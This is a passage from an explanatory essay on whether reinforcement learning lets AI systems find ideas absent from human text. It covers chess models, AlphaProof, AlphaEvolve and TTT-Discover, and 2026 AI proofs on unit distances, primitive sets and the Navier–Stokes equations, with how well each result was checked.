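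Other researchers have therefore taught models more chess before applying reinforcement learning. *ChessArena* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on conversations about chess rules and tactics, then on selected data from games between language models, and finally with GRPO. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compares several ways to prepare a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model played better than the leading open reasoning models, which are much weaker at chess than masters or dedicated engines.

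Models that first learned to name the best move played most strongly after reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning was often inconsistent with the move they chose. Models that first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, their reasoning matched their moves more often, and their training was more stable. Dionisopoulos and colleagues could also predict a model's strength after reinforcement learning from measurements taken beforehand, including how often the model made things up and how well it reasoned.

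None of these models is known to play chess better than the best people, so they can't show whether a language model would need new concepts to do so. If one reaches that level, its written explanations won't be enough to answer the question. Researchers would have to examine its activations, as they did with AlphaZero, and test whether what they find can improve another player's chess.

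## How AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve reached their results

A computer can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, so a program learning to prove theorems can get feedback as clear as a win at chess. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to use this feedback, applying AlphaZero's learning method to a network already trained on a large amount of human mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, uses language models to search for better programs and mathematical objects. Only AlphaProof's network changes in response to reward, although people often cite both systems as evidence of machine creativity.

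### Proving theorems as a game for one player

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the game AlphaProof plays to prove theorems. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command in the formal language Lean that might apply a known theorem or split one goal into two. Lean rejects invalid tactics, and the game ends when no goals remain. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

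The network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, roughly 50 times over. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. So AlphaProof, unlike AlphaZero, started with human methods. For any position, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

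A tree search uses these suggestions to explore many partial proofs. At each position it picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · π · √N / (n + 1)

Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and π is the probability the network gives the tactic. N counts the visits to the position, n counts how often the search has already tried this tactic there, and c sets how much the search explores. (The full formula also adjusts π with a temperature.) Suppose c is 1 and the search has spent all 99 visits on a tactic with a probability of 0.9. The second term is about 0.09 for that tactic and 0.995 for an untried one with a probability of 0.1. The search therefore tries the second tactic unless Q is much higher for the first. This lets it follow steps to which the network gives a low probability, but only if the network suggests them.

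When the search completes a proof, training makes the proof's tactics more likely and improves the estimate of the steps remaining. Failed attempts don't contribute to the update. This is the same limitation as GRPO's dead zone, but AlphaProof can reach a first success by searching step by step instead of writing a whole correct proof at once.

### Eighty million practice problems

A theorem prover needs many different theorems to practice on, while a chess program can start every game from the same position. People had written far too few theorems in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each problem in several ways, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

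Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time. AlphaProof could still train on a mistranslated problem, because it was a precise statement that the system could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof prioritized new statements and those it solved only some of the time, and it searched more on statements it had failed on.

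This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI processors running for 20 days. AlphaProof improved steadily on problems it had not trained on. By the end, it could solve about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more search.

Reinforcement learning gave AlphaProof an ability that its earlier versions couldn't reach by searching more, at least within the budgets tested. In the pass@k experiments, by contrast, extra attempts often let models without this training catch up. But AlphaProof's starting network had seen only about 5 million tokens of Lean tactics, so some of the improvement probably came from becoming fluent in Lean, which would make familiar mathematics easier to express without adding any mathematical ideas.

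### Practising on variants of one problem

When search alone fails, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which means it keeps training while it works on a problem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, including special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original. The easier variants give it practice at a suitable level, as self-play does in chess.

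A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows how a variant could help. It asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. In the special case b = 1, the two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. Their greatest common divisor is a + 1 when n is odd, because a + 1 divides both, and at most 2 when n is even. The value can therefore settle only if a = 1. This case is easy, and it draws attention to a + 1, which is what the key quantity in the full problem, ab + 1, equals when b = 1.

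This example is only an illustration, but solving an easier related problem is a human strategy. Hubert and colleagues credit it to the mathematician George Pólya, who recommended it in *How to Solve It*. They also gave Gemini 791 examples of problems and variants to learn from. AlphaProof's most distinctive method therefore depends on well-known human advice, which the system can apply hundreds of thousands of times to one problem.

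The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two sets that AlphaProof had not trained on: 258 past IMO problems and 189 from the Putnam, an American university competition.

| Method and average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
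| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Hubert and colleagues say that test-time learning raised performance well beyond what scaling up the search achieved. But 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, and the table has no result for search with 50 TPU-days. Increasing the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems. If search kept improving at the same rate for each tenfold increase in computation, it would reach about 52% on the IMO problems at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500. On the Putnam problems, it would reach about 48% and 53%. These projections are close to the results for test-time learning, and one is higher. Search may well level off before then, which would mean the learning did add a lot, but we can't tell how much from the published comparison.

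### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including the sixth, the hardest in the competition. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), their combined score was 28 out of 42. This was one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

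AlphaProof did not beat the best humans. It needed two to three days of test-time learning for each problem it solved, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Five contestants fully solved even the hardest problem. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model supplied 500 guesses, and AlphaProof had to eliminate the wrong ones. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem within ten minutes of search per guess, but only 7% of those to the sixth.

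Later systems have gone further in competitions. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Engineer News (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. If that is right, AlphaProof Nexus produced new theorems, but we can't tell from these counts whether the proofs contain new ideas.

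### What mathematicians saw in the proofs

The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, graded the solutions and gave them full marks. In DeepMind's announcement, Gowers calls it very impressive that the program could come up with a "non-obvious construction", something he had thought was well beyond the state of the art.

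Lean users who read the proofs that day were also impressed, but for different reasons. In the discussion thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), Floris van Doorn called them "incredibly ugly" and said he couldn't follow some individual steps. The proof for the problem about a and b opens with an induction on the number 12, but the substantive argument is all in the base case and the rest is trivial. Kim Morrison thought the strange syntax showed that AlphaProof was closer to AlphaZero playing against Lean than to a language model imitating human proofs.

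Although the syntax is strange, the argument is familiar. Let m = ab + 1. Since ab leaves a remainder of −1 when divided by m, multiplying a number by a and then by −b leaves its remainder unchanged. Euler's eighteenth-century theorem guarantees that there is a positive exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1, and the same is true of every positive multiple of k. If n is one less than such a multiple, aⁿ leaves the same remainder as −b, so m divides aⁿ + b. By the same reasoning, m divides bⁿ + a.

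With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, m = ab + 1 is 7. At n = 5 the two numbers, aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, are 35 and 245, and 7 divides both. At n = 6 they are 67 and 731, which share no factor above 1. For the greatest common divisor to become constant as n grows, m would have to divide both numbers for every large n. But there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by m. For those n, aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so m would have to divide b + 1. This is possible only if a is 1, and the same argument applied to bⁿ + a shows that b must also be 1.

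Lemmata's blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* finds that AlphaProof's proof more or less matches one of the official ones, apart from the order of its parts. The blogger also tested o4-mini-high, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, which failed in about a dozen attempts but found a valid proof when given the hint to work with ab + 1. So the main obstacle was finding one useful quantity, and a model trained largely on human text could do the rest.

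The hardest problem concerns functions on the rational numbers for which, whatever x and y are, at least one of two equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function, which is two. For f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, the sum takes the values 0 and −2. The difficult part is proving that no function gives three.

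People usually start by proving general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. As far as the blogger could tell, AlphaProof proved nothing general about f. It made up for using fewer general ideas than people do by applying the equations again and again and working through a very long list of cases. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the proof as not very insightful. If reinforcement learning had led AlphaProof to a powerful new concept, we would expect its proof to be shorter or more general than a human one.

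Competition problems aren't the best place to look for new concepts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, points out in the thread that people can solve every IMO problem with a small, well-defined list of techniques. Hubert and colleagues agree that these problems draw on a "known fixed library of mathematical concepts". They think research mathematics will be harder because it requires adding new concepts to the library.

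AlphaProof's results at the IMO weren't new, since the organisers already had solutions, but at least one of its proofs was unlike any that the blogger had seen. The network's skill at choosing tactics is reusable, because it helps on unfamiliar problems. That skill could include concepts nobody has named. Researchers had looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, but Hubert and colleagues didn't do this with AlphaProof's network and measured it by the problems it solved.

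### Searching with a frozen model

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works on programs instead of formal proofs. A user describes a problem, supplies a simple starting program, and writes an evaluator that runs any program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks good programs from its collection and shows them to a Gemini model, which proposes changes. The evaluator scores the changed programs, and the best join the collection. Because this saves partial progress, the system can reach solutions that the model would almost never write in one attempt, as in the earlier example with ten unlikely steps. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also keeps programs of different kinds, so that one early success doesn't dominate the collection.

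AlphaEvolve doesn't change the Gemini model's parameters, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes it as prompting a frozen language model. Only the collection of programs that the model sees improves. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore evidence about search with a text-trained model, and they don't show what reinforcement learning can add. However, Google had tuned these Gemini models before AlphaEvolve used them, so earlier reinforcement learning may have influenced the program changes they propose.

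AlphaEvolve also relies on ideas from its users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the system, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best guided it to valid solutions. An evaluator that rewards progress in the right direction can contain much of the insight needed to solve a problem, so part of the credit for a new result may belong to the person who designed the evaluator.

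### Forty-eight multiplications

The system's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the standard method needs 64 multiplications. When the entries are themselves large matrices, adding them takes much less computation than multiplying them, so mathematicians look for methods that use fewer multiplications, even if they need more additions.

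Multiplying two complex numbers shows how extra additions and subtractions can replace a multiplication. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications if ac, bd, ad and bc are calculated separately. But ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, which reuses ac and bd, so three multiplications are enough.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48. Applied repeatedly to 4,096×4,096 matrices, this method uses 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer.

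The claim to be first needs a qualification, because a method with 48 multiplications had existed since 1968. Shmuel Winograd had noticed that

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so the method can calculate them once and reuse them. In the 4×4 case, it needs 32 multiplications for the 16 entries, 8 for the rows of the first matrix and 8 for the columns of the second, for a total of 48. But Winograd's formula assumes that xy equals yx, which holds for complex numbers but not for matrices, so the formula fails on the matrix blocks that Strassen's method multiplies. Among methods that work on blocks, AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen's 49 multiplications.

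AlphaEvolve's method is a new construction that people can state exactly and use wherever Strassen's applies, but it is less clearly a new concept. Mathematicians learned from Strassen's work the general idea that they could save multiplications by combining entries before multiplying, and they have used it ever since to look for better methods. AlphaEvolve's method, with 48 multiplications, applies the same idea more efficiently. It doesn't by itself explain why 48 is possible or suggest how to improve on the best methods for matrices of other sizes.

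AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, also set records for matrix multiplication. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how it played a game in which each move added one multiplication to a method, and it earned more reward for finishing in fewer moves. AlphaTensor trained its network through reinforcement learning, while AlphaEvolve searched with a frozen language model. Both produced the same kind of record, so the form of a discovery does not reliably show whether it came from learning or search.

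Other users have applied AlphaEvolve's constructions in larger arguments. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions researchers who used the system to establish new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. A construction can be useful beyond its original question if people supply the surrounding theory. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, which reports a blog post by Gowers, contrasts finding a single object with proving a claim about every case. AlphaEvolve is built to find objects, because an evaluator can score an object even if nobody understands it.

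### Training during the search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover to improve the model itself during the search. The system applies reinforcement learning to a language model while it works on a single problem. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 candidate solutions, an evaluator scores them, and training uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. A run costs about $500.

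Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which is the wrong aim for someone who needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log E[ exp(βR) ]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and a larger β puts more weight on the best ones. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 2 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise. The safe approach has a far better average, 1 against 0.02. With β set at 10, however, the objective is 10 for the safe approach and about 15.4 for the risky one, so training would favour the risky one. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a fixed value worked badly across different problems.

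TTT-Discover also keeps earlier solutions and starts new attempts from promising ones, so it combines search with learning. It chooses starting points with a formula much like AlphaProof's, and judges each one by the best solution that has come from it rather than by the average.

Some of its results beat the best human ones. In a contest to speed up a calculation on graphics processors, its program ran in 2,198 microseconds on one processor, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. In a past programming contest, it scored 567,062 against the best human's 566,997. Both results are superhuman in the sense used here, even though the second lead is only about 0.01%.

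### AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover on the same problem

Both systems worked on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B. Subtracting each number in B from each number in A gives a list of differences, and the aim is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. If A is {1, 2} and B is {3, 4}, the difference −2 occurs twice. If A is {1, 4} and B is {2, 3}, every difference occurs only once, which is the best possible result.

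As n grows, the smallest achievable count for the most common difference approaches a fixed fraction of n. Nobody knows the fraction exactly, but any good pattern for dividing the numbers proves an upper limit on it. The systems look for a step function, which is a list of numbers giving the share of each stretch of the numbers that goes into A. A program can calculate the upper limit from this list, and a lower limit is a better result.

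| Source of the pattern | Upper limit | Parameters change during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | No |
| TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | Yes |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | Yes |

TTT-Discover's improvement on AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record. But the two systems used different language models and different amounts of computation, so the table can't show that learning caused the larger improvement. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that TTT-Discover fell just short of the human record when it used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the abilities a model has from earlier training matter a great deal.

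Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran fairer comparisons. They gave gpt-oss-120b 25,600 independent attempts without training, as many as TTT-Discover makes, and gave the same number to OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. Neither run produced the record. This is reasonable evidence that training helped, although training also uses extra computation. The comparison with OpenEvolve is weaker, because its long prompts often left the model without enough room to finish its answer. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) claims that TTT-Discover was never compared with repeated sampling using equal resources. That overlooks the comparison with the untrained model, at least if resources are measured by the number of attempts.

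Training on one problem can also narrow a model too far. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* found that performance with ordinary GRPO on programming tasks peaked after one or two steps and then declined. The evaluator in those tasks gave detailed scores from the start, so long exploration was less necessary. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) found that more varied attempts did not help on the harder minimum overlap problem. Qwen3-8B reached an upper bound of about 0.38216 with a method that kept its attempts more varied, compared with 0.38206 without it. These runs used only a few hundred attempts each, and neither came close to the record.

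*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system, similar to AlphaEvolve, that uses frozen models. The paper reports that this system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Setting a record therefore doesn't always require Google's models or training during the search.

### New records and new ideas

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that discovery problems by definition require ideas beyond all existing human knowledge, but their formal definition of a discovery requires only a solution that scores higher than the previous record. A better step function for the minimum overlap problem meets that definition even if a standard optimisation technique produced it. Such a result can be new without containing a new idea, just as the product of two forty-digit numbers can be.

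The step function is a new construction, and anyone can check that it proves something nobody had proved before. But a list of numbers that improves a limit in the fifth decimal place doesn't obviously help with other problems. To find a concept in it, someone would have to identify a feature that makes the function good, state it, and use it to improve a different limit.

The trained model could also contain an idea that isn't visible in its best solution. Learning differs most from search in this respect. Suppose a model finds a useful trick once in a million attempts, and a solution needs the trick twice. A model that always starts afresh would need about 10^12 attempts. If training makes the trick common after its first success, the second use takes few extra attempts, and the model can apply the trick without having it in the prompt. AlphaEvolve gets some of the same benefit by giving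 the model a program that already contains the trick. But the model has to identify the trick and where else it applies, and it won't have the trick on the next problem unless the prompt includes the program again.

TTT-Discover trains a model to find one excellent solution to one problem, so the model doesn't have to learn a technique that works on other problems. To test whether it learns one anyway, researchers could train a model on the minimum overlap problem, then compare it with the original model on another problem that asks for a step function, such as the autocorrelation inequalities that Yuksekgonul and colleagues also studied. If the trained model did better even with none of its earlier solutions in the prompt, it would have learned something reusable. That might still be a standard programming technique, so researchers would also have to identify what the model had learned and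 check whether people already knew it.

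## Whether the mathematics of 2026 contains new ideas

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve depend on a program that can score each attempt. In 2026, general-purpose language models, trained on text and then with reinforcement learning, began to solve open problems by writing ordinary proofs. If reinforcement learning has given these models ideas absent from human text, mathematicians should be able to find some in these proofs. But Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

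### How well checked the results are

Early announcements deserved suspicion. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had actually found existing papers that contained the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The evidence for the main results of 2026 is much better because many of the proofs have a computer-checked version in Lean.

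| Result | Checked in Lean | Examined by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Yes | Nine mathematicians published a simplified proof |
| Primitive sets (May) | Yes | Eight authors rewrote and extended the proof |
| Ten results from OpenAI (August) | All ten | OpenAI's staff vouch for the manuscripts |
| Five problems from Epoch AI's benchmark (September) | All five | Thomas Bloom wrote informal summaries |
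| Navier–Stokes equations (September) | Yes | Experts commented on the method when it appeared |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October) | About 42% of main results | A few; OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 |

Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for the August results contain no gaps. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, while AI generated the mathematical arguments.

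A Lean check rules out logical errors, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. The check also doesn't test whether the argument is new.

More than half of the main results in the October release have no Lean version, and for most of those, readers can rely only on OpenAI's claim that they are correct. The company calls the manuscripts raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the three withdrawn papers all failed because of one wrong sign.

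The most striking result claimed in the release is a proof by OpenAI's model that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that proving this would win a person an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. His comment addresses the result's importance but doesn't identify a new idea in the proof. Mathematicians had not confirmed the claim at the time of the release, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

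OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get these manuscripts, and Sutherland wants it to publish the ones the model failed to solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a clearer success rate. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures he considered important and difficult. Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's October release.

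### Unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point is one unit from at most four others. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid until a longer distance became the unit. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Dividing every length by √65 turns these into unit distances.

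With larger grids and better choices than 65, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing arrangements that reach n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which one explicit choice yields an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is far too small to notice in any drawing but enough to refute the conjecture.

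Each grid point can be written as a complex number a + bi, and two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. One number with absolute value 1 is (3 + 4i)/5, which equals (2 + i)/(2 − i) and comes from factoring the prime 5 as (2 + i)(2 − i). Other primes that factor this way give more such numbers, but each extra prime makes the denominators larger, so the construction needs a finer grid with more points.

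Erdős's construction uses more and more primes within this one number system, while the model's proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. In these systems a single ordinary prime, such as 101, can split into many pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 1,024 combinations for ten pairs and more than a million for twenty, while the denominators stay bounded. In most sequences of number systems, other quantities would grow fast enough to cancel this gain. The proof avoids this by using infinite class field towers, special sequences that number theorists have studied since the 1960s.

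Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier work. Researchers had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. A counting argument in the proof resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The mathematicians identify the growing number systems as a novel ingredient, but even these had led to constructions in neighbouring fields. The proof is therefore best described as an unexpected link between fields.

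Experts differ over how impressive this link is. Noga Alon calls the construction elegant and clever. Bloom says he was somewhat less surprised once he learned that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He thinks people missed it because finding it meant working seriously on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persisting with other number systems, and knowing the relevant theory. He also notes that it provides no powerful new geometric tool, whereas a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed one.

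Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of finding a proof using the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because someone without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. A ten-bit hint is one of only 1,024, so a machine could try them all.

Gowers's hints for the unit distance problem include looking for a counterexample and using number systems of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. He suspects the full list is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of *different* distances among points would need a much longer list, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He calls this wild speculation, and he expects AI to soon produce solutions that are harder to explain away.

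### Primitive sets

A better candidate for a new idea comes from a less famous problem. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. For the set of all primes, the total is about 1.64. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture by a method that came from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro.

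In one version of the argument, each number is a pool of water that drains into its divisors. If q is a power of a prime p and divides n, a fraction log p / log n of the water in pool n flows to pool n/q. From 12, about 44% flows to 4, 28% to 6 and 28% to 3. The shares add up to 100% because log 3 + log 2 + log 2 = log 12.

The flow is set up so that the amount of water passing through each number n is about 1/(n log n). The total crossing from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is then about 1. Each drop moves from a number to one of its divisors, so it can't pass through two members of a primitive set. All the water that passes through the members later crosses x, so the members' combined total can't be much more than 1.

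Every part of this argument is old. The rule for the shares uses the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in number theory, and the random process is a Markov chain. Earlier work on primitive sets had implicitly used a simpler process that always removes the largest prime factor, taking 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues point out that a broader version of the conjecture, suited to this simpler process, is false by a factor of about 1.78, which helps explain why changing the process was useful.

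They call the method new and say that the literature seems to have overlooked it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. They include Jared Lichtman, who proved the previous bound, and the Fields Medalist Terence Tao, so they are well placed to judge. But one of the eight lists OpenAI as his affiliation, and all of them have some interest in the method's success. Other people have now used the method, so readers need not rely on the opinion of these eight alone.

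### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous question is whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September an OpenAI system produced a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster, while its total energy stays finite. An outside force acts on the fluid throughout. The difficulty is keeping this force smooth, since an infinite force could trivially produce infinite speed.

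Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a strategy for this, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, called layers, into one solution whose speed becomes infinite. The layers' combined force was not smooth enough to settle the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's system and a rival team using AI both relied heavily on this work and appear to have overcome the remaining obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Experts trace the overall strategy to people, though the step that makes the force smooth could contain a new technique.

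The rival team was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, using several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and says that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. An idea that appears in no published text can therefore still reach a model through a user's chats.

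### Has anyone reused the idea?

Experts can argue indefinitely about whether a combination of old techniques counts as a new idea. A more practical test is whether anyone has used the combination to solve a different problem or to prove a known result much more simply. Improving a number in the original theorem wouldn't count. This test follows Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, since passing it means someone has learned the idea and found it useful beyond one task.

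The method for primitive sets has worked on several other problems. Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove another 1966 conjecture, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. It also gave a shorter proof of a conjecture that Lichtman had already settled, and a proof of a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, long seen as a unifying statement for the field. Przemek Chojecki, working with GPT-5.4, answered a separate question of Erdős by similar methods. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that versions of the results hold for polynomials and permutations. But the method doesn't readily extend to a related problem about real numbers, which lack the divisor structure it needs.

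GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the main conjecture on its own, and a similar run solved the problem about chains. The first proof contained a reusable idea, which the model and mathematicians developed together into a general method. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people contributed the downward process and suggested two of the supporting results. The authors then wrote the final proofs.

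The unit distance proof has not clearly passed this test. Bloom expected number theorists to look for similar constructions elsewhere in discrete geometry, but the follow-up work cited in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is mainly about finding a larger ε for the same problem. Infinite towers of number systems would have passed decades ago, when researchers applied them to codes, but people came up with that idea. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers are also a human idea that would already have passed, since the two had used them on several equations. The test would have to apply to whatever the AI added to these ideas.

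It is too early to tell whether most of the other results contain new ideas. GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is a promising case. The conjecture is that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. When k is 3, the only tree is a path of two links, so the claim is that if there are more than n/2 links, at least two of them share a point.

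For every possible ordering of the n points, the proof counts the points linked to the first one. With m links, the average count is 2m/n. An inductive argument shows that if the network lacks some tree with k points, this average is at most k − 2, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. Averaging over all orderings is a familiar technique, so any new idea is probably in the induction. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. They also say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested it or Astra's other four proofs.

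Reuse also depends on whether people can understand the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the October paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A good idea in such a paper could go unused for years, so a lack of reuse this soon is weak evidence that a proof contains nothing new.

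### What produced the idea

Even if the method for primitive sets is a concept absent from human text, we don't know whether reinforcement learning produced it. OpenAI has not published the full training recipe for GPT-5.4 Pro or released its base model, so outsiders can't tell whether the base model could already write the argument occasionally. If it couldn't, GPT-5.4 Pro might still have gained that ability by imitating written solutions during later training.

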